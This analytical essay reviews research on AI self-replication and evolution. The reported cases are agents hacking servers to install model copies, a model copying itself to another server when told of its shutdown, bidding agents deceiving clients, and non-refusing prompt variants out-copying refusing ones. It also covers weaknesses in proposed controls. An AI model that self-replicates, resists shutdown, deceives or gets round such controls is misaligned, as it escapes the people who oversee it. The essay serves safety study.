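The April paper asks whether AI is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry calls the comparison overblown because the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a lineage shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection in wild animals, whereas people have bred AI for its entire history. Müller and colleagues agree about the virus's history and say that AI may be only at the first steps, but they reply that Boudry misread them. They meant that people knew all the conceivable routes to new animal-borne diseases before the pandemic and could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all those routes and expects that predicting which AI might cause trouble will be just as hard.

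As amended, the comparison is about regulation and doesn't indicate how much time is left. The authors' other general argument appeals to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This principle can justify early measures, but it cannot show that the danger is close. The authors also point out that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution, though he allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

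Boudry finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, either by accident or because someone releases it on purpose, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted decades without a truly catastrophic result. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. The parasite comparison is reassuring only to the extent that feral AI would depend on people as a parasite depends on its host. At least for now, feral AI would need people to maintain the electricity supply and the networks, but it would not need any particular person to be well.

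Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but hard to apply without measurable thresholds. Lewontin's three conditions (variation, heredity and differential reproduction) offer a starting point. The most specific evidence offered that the threat is near comes from tests in which AI copied itself, and anyone can check whether those tests met the three conditions.

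### Tests in which language models copied themselves

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 language models the same software tools and told each resulting system to copy itself to another machine. A trial succeeded if the copy ran separately and responded to requests. Each system had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 succeeded at least once. The two best succeeded in 70% of trials, and one model small enough for a personal computer succeeded in 30%. The researchers supplied the access credentials and a machine with suitable hardware, so they did not test whether a system could obtain a computer without permission.

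The authors' reply cites this study as evidence that AI has copied itself "without explicit prompting". That result comes from one constructed scenario with one model. The researchers asked the model to read a notice that an upgrade would shut down the old system, and to try to keep that system operating and preserve its ongoing processes. The model copied the old system to another server. The researchers had not told it to make a copy, but copying was one way to follow their instructions. The result shows a risk of giving ambiguous instructions, but it is only weak evidence of any general tendency to replicate.

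*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study for Palisade Research, added the step of gaining unauthorised access. The researchers told agents to break into a prepared server and install a working language model there. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model directing the attempt | Model it copied | Attempts | Working copies | Success rate |
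|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 9 | 19% |
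| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The highest rate, 81%, is for a model copying another model rather than itself. Only the four Qwen models could copy their own weights. The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers and had no access to theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead. If Opus 4.6 sets up a copy of Qwen, the next generation has Qwen's abilities.

In a further test, Qwen3.6-27B received one prompt on one machine and produced a chain of three copies on servers in three other countries, with each copy making the next. The process took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

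Air and colleagues simplified several steps. Each target had a single, fairly easy weakness, none of the defences that real companies use, and login details that real applications rarely expose. The prompt named the machine to attack, and that machine had the expensive processors that a large model needs. The researchers think that finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Security experts said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably attract attention.

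In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether small models could copy themselves without access to a datacenter. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that a model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps in copying but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would be able to do the whole task by the end of 2026.

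The headlines about household devices combine two separate experiments. In one, which Nolan describes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026), researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but the Chinese report *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026) gives its speed as 0.39 tokens a second, at which a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes. The researchers had installed the pieces by hand, so the model had not copied itself onto the boxes.

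In the other experiment, a program directed by a language model tried to spread through eight cloud computers configured to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. According to 华尔街见闻, it installed a smaller model with eight billion parameters, so GLM-5.2, like Claude, did not reproduce itself.

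This test was also easier than a real attack. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the machines required no login, that the researchers had instructed the programs to spread, and that the testing software had launched them. Nolan quotes him as saying the experiment "was engineered to succeed". His criticism is fair about present danger, but it matters less to whether models can set up a copy once they have access, which the test did measure.

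These studies also bear on the argument about cognitive ability. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, models that scored higher on a general benchmark tended to be better at copying themselves (a correlation of 0.69). In the Palisade tests, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% within three releases of Claude Opus. Nobody reported selecting those models for skill at replication. The ability to copy appears to be a correlated trait that improves as developers make models more useful. This supports the concern about ability but provides little evidence about motives.

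### Copying without demonstrated selection

Copying alone does not satisfy Lewontin's conditions, since identical copies give selection nothing to act on.

| System | Heritable variation | Inheritance | Differences in copying success between variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Copying errors | Many generations | Yes, through competition |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Changes written by AI | Many generations | Yes, through scores that people chose |
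| Pan and colleagues | None intended | One generation | Not tested |
| Air and colleagues | None intended | Three generations | Not tested |
| Zhou and Freeman | Notes left for later copies | Several generations | Not shown |

Pan and colleagues deliberately excluded variation from their tests by counting a copy only if it had the same functions as the original. The three-copy chain in the Palisade study passed on the same weights and prompt each time. Its copies differed in details such as startup scripts, but those differences would matter for evolution only if later copies inherited them and some spread better as a result.

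In some Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the model's weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine. A lineage that did this in every generation would lose any change in its weights, because each new copy would start from the published version. Changes could accumulate only in its prompt, notes or code.

The notes in Anthropic's tests come closest to heritable variation. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This is inheritance of learned changes, one of the mechanisms that the April paper warns about. But the rise could occur even if every lineage left the same number of copies, since each generation could add useful advice. In the Price equation, that would be a positive transmission term with no selection. To show selection, researchers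 would have to start lineages with different notes and find that some notes became more common because their lineages left more copies.

The missing condition may not be hard to supply. In the Palisade study, the largest Qwen model refused 327 of 421 attempts at the third step of a chain, and refusals depended partly on how the researchers had worded the task. Since the agents copied their prompt along with their weights, later copies could inherit a change in wording. If the original refused as often as in that test, a variant that never refused would leave about 4.5 times as many copies from the same number of attempts, assuming both succeeded equally often when they tried. No test has yet let prompts vary and compete.

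A lineage must also last long enough for selection to act. At the third step, the largest Qwen model produced working copies in six of the 94 attempts it did not refuse. At that rate, a copy would need about 16 such attempts to replace itself once, and more for the population to grow. If refusals count as attempts, it would need about 70 to replace itself.

If growth did become possible, the speed of evolution would depend heavily on the hardware. A Palisade copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies on household devices to double only every few days. A variant with the takers' advantage needs 34 generations to grow from one program in a million to half of the population. That would take less than a day and a half at one hour per generation, but more than three months at three days per generation. Both figures assume that the copies never run short of machines.

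## Experiments that put language-model agents under selection

Unlike the self-copying tests, several experiments from 2024 to 2026 let agents that differ from one another succeed or fail, and the researchers' software does the copying. The best controlled is the arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues published in October 2026.

### Two markets for arithmetic

In each round, all twenty agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. One of the two markets fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens. The other charged one unit for each token the agent wrote and had no fine for wrong answers. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a rewritten copy of a profitable survivor replaced it. Each market ran ten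 times, for 25 rounds each time.

All prompts descended from one short text, which told the model that it worked for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit its answer with a tool. Each new agent inherited only its prompt and started with 1,000 units.

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent's balance changed each round by 100 minus the number of tokens it wrote. The average agent in the first round wrote 309 tokens, so it lost 209 units. At that rate it would go bankrupt in its fifth round. An agent that wrote 160 tokens, the average in the last round, would lose 60 units a round and go bankrupt in its seventeenth. Only agents that wrote 100 tokens or fewer could last indefinitely. The average agent was still losing money when the experiment ended, so shorter answers would still have been an advantage.

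The market that paid for accuracy was about as harsh at first. An agent that answered 37% of problems correctly would lose 215 units a round on average. It would break even at 80% accuracy and gain 70 units a round at 94%, the level the population eventually reached. This helps explain why this market had only 0.74 bankruptcies a round, compared with 1.99 in the other.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Founding lineages left, of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
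|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The evolved prompts are easy to read. Those from the accuracy market contained the instruction "Double-check your calculations", while one from the token market began "You are a silent calculator".

### What the neutral condition separates

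A language model wrote the mutations, and its rewrites may have raised accuracy even if accuracy was not rewarded, for example by routinely adding "work step by step" to prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran the neutral condition, a control in which prompts were removed and chosen as parents at random, so that no prompt had an advantage in being copied.

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.117), but the researchers could not rule out a bias in the rewriting. The 57-point rise in the accuracy market therefore cannot all be attributed to selection. The last round gives firmer evidence of selection, with accuracy at 94% in the accuracy market and 67% in the neutral condition, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). Token use was also higher in the accuracy market, but not significantly.

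The evidence that accuracy collapsed in the token market is stronger. Accuracy fell from its starting level (p = 0.020) and ended 57 points below the neutral condition (p = 0.005). If rewriting does tend to make prompts more careful, selection reversed that tendency there.

The neutral condition estimates the part of the change that the Price equation attributes to imperfect transmission. The estimate may not carry over exactly to the markets, because the bias could depend on the prompt being rewritten. For example, a model may add working steps to a plain prompt but leave them out when it rewrites one that requires silence. Letting the evolved prompts from each market change for a few generations without selection would test this. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) applies the same principle to computer programs, removing selection to see where a language model's rewriting leads.

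### Why accuracy fell when nobody paid for errors

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was correlated with token use. The correlation was 0.82 across all agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so the markets did not create it. The model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps, and the researchers had switched off the separate reasoning it can do before answering. Prompts that suppressed the steps therefore reduced both token costs and accuracy.

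The researchers chose arithmetic because this link was already well known. The link would probably be much weaker in a model with a calculator, and the same penalty on tokens might do little harm. The experiment shows that penalizing one trait can change another, but the size of the effect is specific to this model and task.

The lineages provide separate evidence of selection. Many more founding lineages disappeared from the token market than from the neutral condition. In eight of the token market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from one founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. A difference in turnover cannot explain this, because both conditions replaced almost the same number of agents, about two a round.

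Whether the outcome counts as a population-level hazard depends on the customers. A population that was right one time in ten would badly serve a buyer who needed correct answers, and no agent had aimed at that result. But the simulated buyers paid for every answer, and few real customers would do that if they could check the work. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore expect poor performance to spread mainly where customers can't check the work or don't bother to.

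Some developers already use this kind of selection deliberately. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a system, intended to improve reasoning, in which agents that contribute to a rewarded result accumulate wealth, survive longer and are more likely to seed new variants. In one run, the agents that carried out tasks left far more descendants than those that planned them.

### The earlier study without a neutral condition

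In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied whether agents would learn to be generous. Twelve agents played the Donor Game, in which one player gives up some of its resources and another receives double the amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each player does better by keeping its own resources. A donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, so a reputation for generosity could bring a player larger donations.

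After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived and six new ones joined. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies and modified them to write its own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. The agents' instructions included the rules of the game and the fact that the best-performing half would survive.

Populations built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average, those built on GPT-4o became less so, and those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. The Claude runs varied widely. Cooperation developed in three of the five, where agents gave away 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, but not in the other two, where they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a threshold in first-generation giving may separate the two outcomes, though five runs are too few to establish this.

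Selection may have produced these results, if generous agents did better because others rewarded them, or Claude may have written a more generous strategy each time it modified the advice. The data contain signs of both. In the best Claude run, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Claude's new agents were also often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while GPT-4o's were often less generous.

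Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not separate the two. Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition to their experiment for this reason, but nobody has yet run one for the Donor Game, so it is still unclear how much of Claude's growing generosity was due to selection.

The experiments also differ in whether agents could plan for survival, which matters for hazards that no program intends. Agents in the Donor Game knew how survival worked and could plan for it. Planning cannot explain what evolved in the arithmetic market, because agents there could not plan for survival.

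### Hundreds of users who imitate successful peers

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) modelled a much larger population of 512 users, each with an AI assistant built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user also chose an attitude for the assistant, either Collective or Selfish. The models had written the strategies in advance, first in words and then as code, with 512 for each combination of model, attitude and game. Hundreds of assistants could then play thousands of games without further calls to a language model.

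The assistants played three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- In the Public Goods Game, players keep one unit or contribute it to a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally among everyone.
- In the Collective Risk Dilemma, everyone receives two units if at least half of the group contributes. Players who don't contribute keep an extra unit either way.
- In the Common Pool Resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the larger harvest from a full stock, it disappears permanently.

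After each generation of games, every user compared results with one random peer and might copy that peer's model and attitude. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer with the largest possible advantage only 73% of the time. Models and attitudes also occasionally changed at random. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times, for 2,000 generations each.

All three models competed in one mixed population. The table gives the average shares of users over the last 100 generations. Welfare is scaled from 0% (the worst possible total payoff) to 100% (the best).

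| Game | Group size | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Users choosing Collective | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | 4 | 37% | 44% | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| Collective Risk | 4 | 37% | 17% | 47% | 18% | 57% |
| Common Pool | 4 | 8% | 84% | 8% | 56% | 91% |
| Public Goods | 64 | 9% | 18% | 73% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective Risk | 64 | 6% | 7% | 87% | 9% | 23% |
| Common Pool | 64 | 47% | 19% | 35% | 19% | 15% |

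In groups of 64, Selfish assistants took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. The 23% in the Collective Risk Dilemma is also a collapse, because a group of 64 scores about 24% even when nobody contributes.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups partly to selection between groups. If half of all users choose Collective, one in 16 groups of four will contain only Collective assistants by chance. These groups do well, and other users copy their members. A group of 64 would almost never contain only Collective assistants.

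Part of the effect of group size in the Public Goods Game comes from its rules, which double the fund regardless of how many players share it. A contributor gives up one unit and gets back two units divided by the size of the group, for a net loss of 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 units in a group of 64.

An instruction to be selfish or cooperative is a poor guide to what a population of assistants will do. When the researchers made users four times as sensitive to differences in success, 87% of users in Common Pool groups of four ended up with Selfish Gemini assistants, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. Those assistants restrained themselves enough to preserve the stock. In groups of 64, even populations made up entirely of Gemini's Collective strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare.

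The study has no neutral condition, but this matters less than it did in the Donor Game. Random changes favoured neither attitude, so without selection Collective users would average 50% over many runs. Their share in large groups was far lower, at 9% to 19%, which suggests that selection reduced it. Weaker selection raised the share to between 23% and 36%, which also fits this explanation.

Like Hardin's herders, the users in this model don't want the common stock to disappear, but each copies whatever seems to work for others. The experiment shows how selfish strategies can spread but not how they originate, because the researchers asked the language models to write those strategies at the start. It also leaves out any means of identifying or excluding free riders, which real communities often have.

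### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that compete for contracts. Each of its 50 scenarios has a client with requirements and two bidders with private descriptions of what they can offer. In one example, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer needs 21 days, and the other charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet the client's requirements, so both have a reason to lie.

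After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened, drew a lesson and rewrote its own instructions. The table shows results for agents that were not told either that they could deceive or that they must be honest. GPT-4o acted as the client, and a separate GPT-4o auditor compared each bidder's statements with its private description.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Sessions with a deceptive claim | Turns with a deceptive claim |
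|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

At least 84% of sessions already contained some deception, so it did not emerge during the experiment, although the paper's wording suggests it did. Deception became more frequent after agents revised their instructions. On average, the share of turns with a deceptive claim rose from 48% to 63%, while the share of contracts won rose from about 6% to 37%. The extra deception may have caused some of that success, but the agents could also have learned to address the client's requirements more directly, and the study does not separate the two effects.

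Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that, once common, prevents rare alternatives from spreading. Testing this requires a population in which alternatives can spread or disappear, and their experiment did not have one. Only one of the two bidders revised its instructions, and it did so once. Each agent had exactly one successor, a later version of itself, whether it won or lost. The selection term of the Price equation is therefore zero, and all of the change comes from transmission.

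In a version that permitted bidders to misrepresent themselves, Gemini's notes show an explicit choice to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen's in 60%, although the agents were never told to revise their instructions toward deception. This is learning by agents that pursue a goal, unlike the blind adaptation in the arithmetic market.

The study also told agents to become either more honest or more deceptive, then tested strategies learned in one scenario in nine others. Deceptive strategies carried over well, and Gemini and Qwen won every new contract with them. Qwen's honesty-guided strategies won 67%, far above the 11% to 22% for agents that had not revised their instructions. But the label "honesty-guided" is doubtful, because the auditor counted more deceptive claims per session from honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi agents than from agents that received neither instruction. Those claims did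 appear in fewer turns. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how truly honest agents would have done.

### Training on what audiences prefer

Competition can also change a model through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write two versions of each sales pitch, campaign statement and social media post. A simulated audience of 20 people with different personalities chose between the versions. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

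Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's posts became more popular under the same training method, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

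The paper's summary sometimes combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from the simpler training method and the rise from the other. With the simpler method, misrepresentation in Llama's pitches rose only slightly, from 2.28% to 2.41%. The effect on buyers appears to be real, since people preferred the trained model's pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons.

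Choosing the better of two messages is selection in Price's broad sense, like passing students in a course. It does not meet Lewontin's conditions, because the messages leave no offspring and no model becomes more numerous. El and Zou show that pressure to please an audience can push a single model towards deception. They did not test whether deceptive models would then displace honest ones in a market.

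### Traits that selection ignores

In the arithmetic market, accuracy changed in a consistent direction because it was tied to token use. A trait with no such tie should drift in no consistent direction. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) reports this drift in very small language models that pass on a text. Each model learns to reproduce the text, which also contains the instructions for training its successor, and errors in reproducing it act as mutations. The experiments ran in a sandbox without network access.

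In a population of 100 such models, selection raised the share of exact copies among an agent's offspring from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations. A single lineage then also carried rules for catching falling blocks in a simple game. Hintze chose successors by how well those rules worked, and the rules were perfect after 107 steps. Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its success, and 26 of them had changed after 300 steps. A third carried an unused short story, which lost its title and some of its words.

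In an early trial, Hintze favoured models that used few resources to copy themselves, without checking that their offspring could reproduce. One mutant reduced its resource use by barely training its successor. It supplied 99 of the 100 parents in one generation, which caused the population to die out in the next.

In the simplest of Hintze's models, every mutation observed in working code was fatal, whereas all 1,751 agents in the arithmetic market submitted an answer in every round. Mutating prompts therefore gives selection many more working variants to choose from than mutating most code does.

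These experiments also suggest that a desirable trait needs support to last. If nothing rewards an agent's honesty and nothing in the model ties honesty to a rewarded trait, repeated rewriting may gradually remove it. This is an extrapolation from results on stories and facts in tiny models, and a large language model's training may lead it to keep restoring honest instructions. Measuring honesty in a neutral condition would show which tendency is stronger.

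### What small populations and artificial tasks leave open

The studies differ most in what they allow to multiply.

| Study | What is inherited | What selects | Do agents know the rules? | Is drift controlled for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompt | Bankruptcy and copying of profitable agents | No | Yes, by a neutral condition |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Survivors' strategies, as advice | Survival of the richest half | Yes, including how survival works | No |
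| Willis and colleagues | Choice of model and attitude | Imitation of successful users | They know the games but not the imitation | Partly, by 100 runs and unbiased mutation |
| Ying and colleagues | The agent's own revised instructions | Nothing, since each agent has one successor | Yes | Does not apply |
| El and Zou | One model's adjusted weights | An audience chooses messages, not models | They know the task | Does not apply |
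| Hintze | Text that trains the next model | Computing budget or a task score | No | Partly, by tracking unselected text |

Chance has a large influence in small populations. In Tanaka's (2026) *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, GPT-4o agents settled on a shared name for an object by learning from one another's choices. The winning name varied from run to run with eight agents, but with 800, a slight preference for one name decided the outcome every time.

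According to a standard formula from population genetics, a single variant with no advantage has a 5% chance of eventually taking over a population of 20. A 2% advantage raises that chance only to about 7%, so an experimenter would need hundreds of runs to detect it. In a population of 800, the same advantage raises the chance from about 0.1% to 3.9%. Experimenters can detect strong selection like that in the token market with 20 agents, but they would probably miss weak selection, which could matter greatly among millions of deployed agents.

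Small experiments also miss rare variants. If one rewrite in 10,000 produced an especially harmful prompt, the chance that at least one of the 1,751 agents in the arithmetic market had such a prompt would be only about 16%.

The prices were also artificial, because real customers usually care about both cost and quality, and none of the markets charged for both. In the last round, agents from the accuracy market averaged 443 tokens and were wrong 6% of the time, while agents from the token market averaged 160 tokens and were wrong 90% of the time. As a rough estimate, if a market charged one unit per token and also fined errors, the accurate agents would do better only if the average fine per error were more than about 337 units. At the original fine of 500, buyers would have to catch about two errors in three. An intermediate type might beat both, but the estimate shows that the direction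 of selection could depend heavily on how often customers check.

The mathematical model of capability and deception predicts that deception will spread through a population because deceptive agents leave more copies. None of these experiments shows this happening. Ying and colleagues found that deception became more common as bidders learned to win, and Pilgrim and colleagues have a design that can separate selection from biased rewriting. Combining the two would test the prediction directly. Bidders would never revise themselves, those that lost too often would go bankrupt, and those that won would be copied, with a neutral condition run alongside. A further condition could add an auditor that removed detected liars, to find out whether the population became honest or merely passed the audit, as in Ofria's test.

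## Proposals to control copying, inheritance and selection

A population of programs stops evolving if copying stops, if copies no longer inherit differences, or if those differences no longer affect how many copies a program leaves. In their April 2026 paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry proposed measures for all three. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they want to "gate replication", treat model variants as genetic material, and reshape selection so that deception is a disadvantage.

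### Limits on copying

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that the three would require human approval before an AI deploys itself or sets itself up on a server. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research states the aim more strongly, saying that human control over AI reproduction must be centralised and "absolute and complete".

A rule that people must approve every copy would be hard to apply to cloud services, which automatically start more copies of a program when demand rises. If one service started 10,000 copies a day and a person spent a minute on each, approval would take 167 hours of work a day. Because selection needs variation, a rule could instead require approval only for each new variant and let software copy the approved ones. An approved program could still spread too far, so the rule would also need to cap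 the number of copies.

Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, proposed limits for robots that evolve in hardware. Such a robot has a digital specification, which software mutates or combines with another robot's. Printers and industrial arms then build the offspring. Eiben and colleagues would restrict reproduction to one or a few centres, where people could test new robots before release, cap the number built each day, and halt evolution with a "kill switch". The cap is meant to prevent a robot population from using up space, energy or raw materials, which it could do even if each robot were harmless.

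Robots need a factory, or reproduction centre, because no 3D printer in 2021 could make a complete robot with its processor, battery and sensors. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, but the copy needs a computer that can run it. Control over computing power is therefore the closest equivalent to a reproduction centre. This control would weaken if small models learned to copy themselves onto household devices. An approval rule also cannot recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

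Restricting self-copying also does not stop people from selecting among programs. No agent in the arithmetic market could copy itself, yet accuracy still collapsed when the market charged for tokens.

### Records of inheritance and limits on variation

Müller and colleagues propose tracking the origin of adapters and merged models and requiring that they be reviewed. Rana and Singh propose requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that also cover system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, reward models and deployment configurations.

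Records let a developer who finds a harmful trait in one variant trace its relatives and repair or withdraw them, though they do not prevent inheritance. In the worked example, takers died out once developers corrected at least a third of the takers' copies in each generation, so whether takers persist could depend on whether developers can find those copies.

Digital evolution researchers have long kept records of ancestry. Tierra's software saved each new genotype once it had copied itself twice, along with its parent's name, so its creator, Thomas Ray, could reconstruct the family tree. But Ray controlled the whole system, whereas AI variants pass between many people. If 5% of records were missing at random, the chance of finding ten successive records intact would be about 60%. People with something to hide would also have a reason not to keep records.

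Rana and Singh propose requiring developers to sign agent variants and be able to revoke them, which would limit variation. A digital signature becomes invalid if anything in the signed file changes, so a computer that ran only signed agents would reject a mutated copy until someone approved it. The signature doesn't cover anything outside the file, however. If an agent leaves notes that later copies read, as in Anthropic's replication tests, its descendants can inherit new behaviour while the signature stays valid.

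Eiben and colleagues would test each robot's specification for safety before construction and destroy any specification that failed. They also consider "value loading", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which designers give a machine values that keep its goals safe. For example, they might build a robot with no drive to reproduce outside the centre. Evolution can remove such values, so people would have to check for them in every new robot. Language models raise the same problem, because testing the original model does not show whether its merged or retrained descendants have kept the effects of its safety training.

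### Changes to what selection rewards

Müller and colleagues propose using routine tests to put deceptive variants at a disadvantage. If deception lets a variant leave 30% more copies, and a test in each generation catches and stops a fraction p of deceptive variants, they outcopy honest ones only while 1.3(1 − p) is greater than 1. Catching 24% of them would therefore be enough to make them leave fewer copies than honest variants. If the test also wrongly stopped 10% of honest variants, it would have to catch about 31% of deceptive ones.

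These requirements are modest, but the calculation assumes that all deceptive variants are equally easy to catch. A variant that passed every test would keep its full advantage, as the organisms that stopped copying during Ofria's test did.

Changing rewards can also alter traits that nobody meant to change. Pilgrim and colleagues drew this lesson from the loss of accuracy in their market and suggested a follow-up that prices accuracy and tokens together. Eiben and colleagues foresaw a physical version, in which robots evolved for a task might dismantle houses for the stones or cut up car tyres for the rubber. Harris's proposal to base copying on objective tasks with an upper limit on fitness would reduce the gains from fooling people but would not prevent such side effects.

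The April paper also calls for licensing, staged releases, audits, override channels, stronger safeguards against abuse and more research on how models work internally. None of these measures alone removes a condition of evolution, but they could help people notice a harmful change and intervene.

### Rana and Singh's call for thresholds

Rana and Singh replied in July 2026 that regulators cannot apply such controls until they can tell which systems need them. They would add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing risk management. It would examine the whole system around a model, including its memory, tools and permissions, for five properties:

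- **Autonomous replication:** the system copies itself or starts new instances.
- **Heritable persistence:** prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies carry over to later versions.
- **Variation:** rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, tool creation or self-modification produces differences.
- **Selection pressure:** rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, market performance, survival or evasion favour some variants.
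- **Environmental access:** the system can use browsers, command lines, cloud resources, robots or an institution's workflows.

Three systems from earlier sections show how the assessment might work. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, in which each agent runs on a language model with fixed weights and rewrites the code around that model. A new agent enters the archive only if its code works and it can still edit code, so every archived agent can produce successors.

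| Property | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | Arithmetic market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Yes, organisms run copying code themselves | Partly: agents write their successors, but a fixed program chooses the parents | No, the experiment's software replaces bankrupt agents |
| Heritable persistence | Yes, machine code | Yes, the agent's code | Yes, the system prompt |
| Variation | Yes, random errors | Yes, self-modification | Yes, a language model rewrites prompts |
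| Selection pressure | Competition for memory and processor time | Mainly benchmark scores, with a preference for agents that have few offspring | Bankruptcy and profit |
| Environmental access | None outside the virtual machine | Command line and file editor, inside a sandbox | One tool, for submitting answers |

All three systems have heritable persistence, variation and selection pressure, and a population evolved in each. The other two properties, autonomous replication and environmental access, matter more to whether people could stop the process and whether it could affect anything outside the system. A regulator who acted only on systems with all five properties would ignore the arithmetic market, although a commercial version could harm customers. Requiring only three would bring in Tierra, which endangered nobody. Rana and Singh do not say how to combine the answers.

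Continual Harness, the 2026 system they cite to show urgency, also lacks a full evolutionary loop. Its agent revises its prompt, skills and memory while it runs. As they describe it, this is one agent improving itself, with no rival copies for selection to act on.

For release, they propose six limits:

- no acquisition of cloud resources by the AI itself
- no unsupervised self-deployment
- signed agent variants that developers can revoke
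- execution inside a sandbox
- independent logs whenever an agent uses a high-risk tool
- shutdown tests, specified in advance, that check whether a system still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions.

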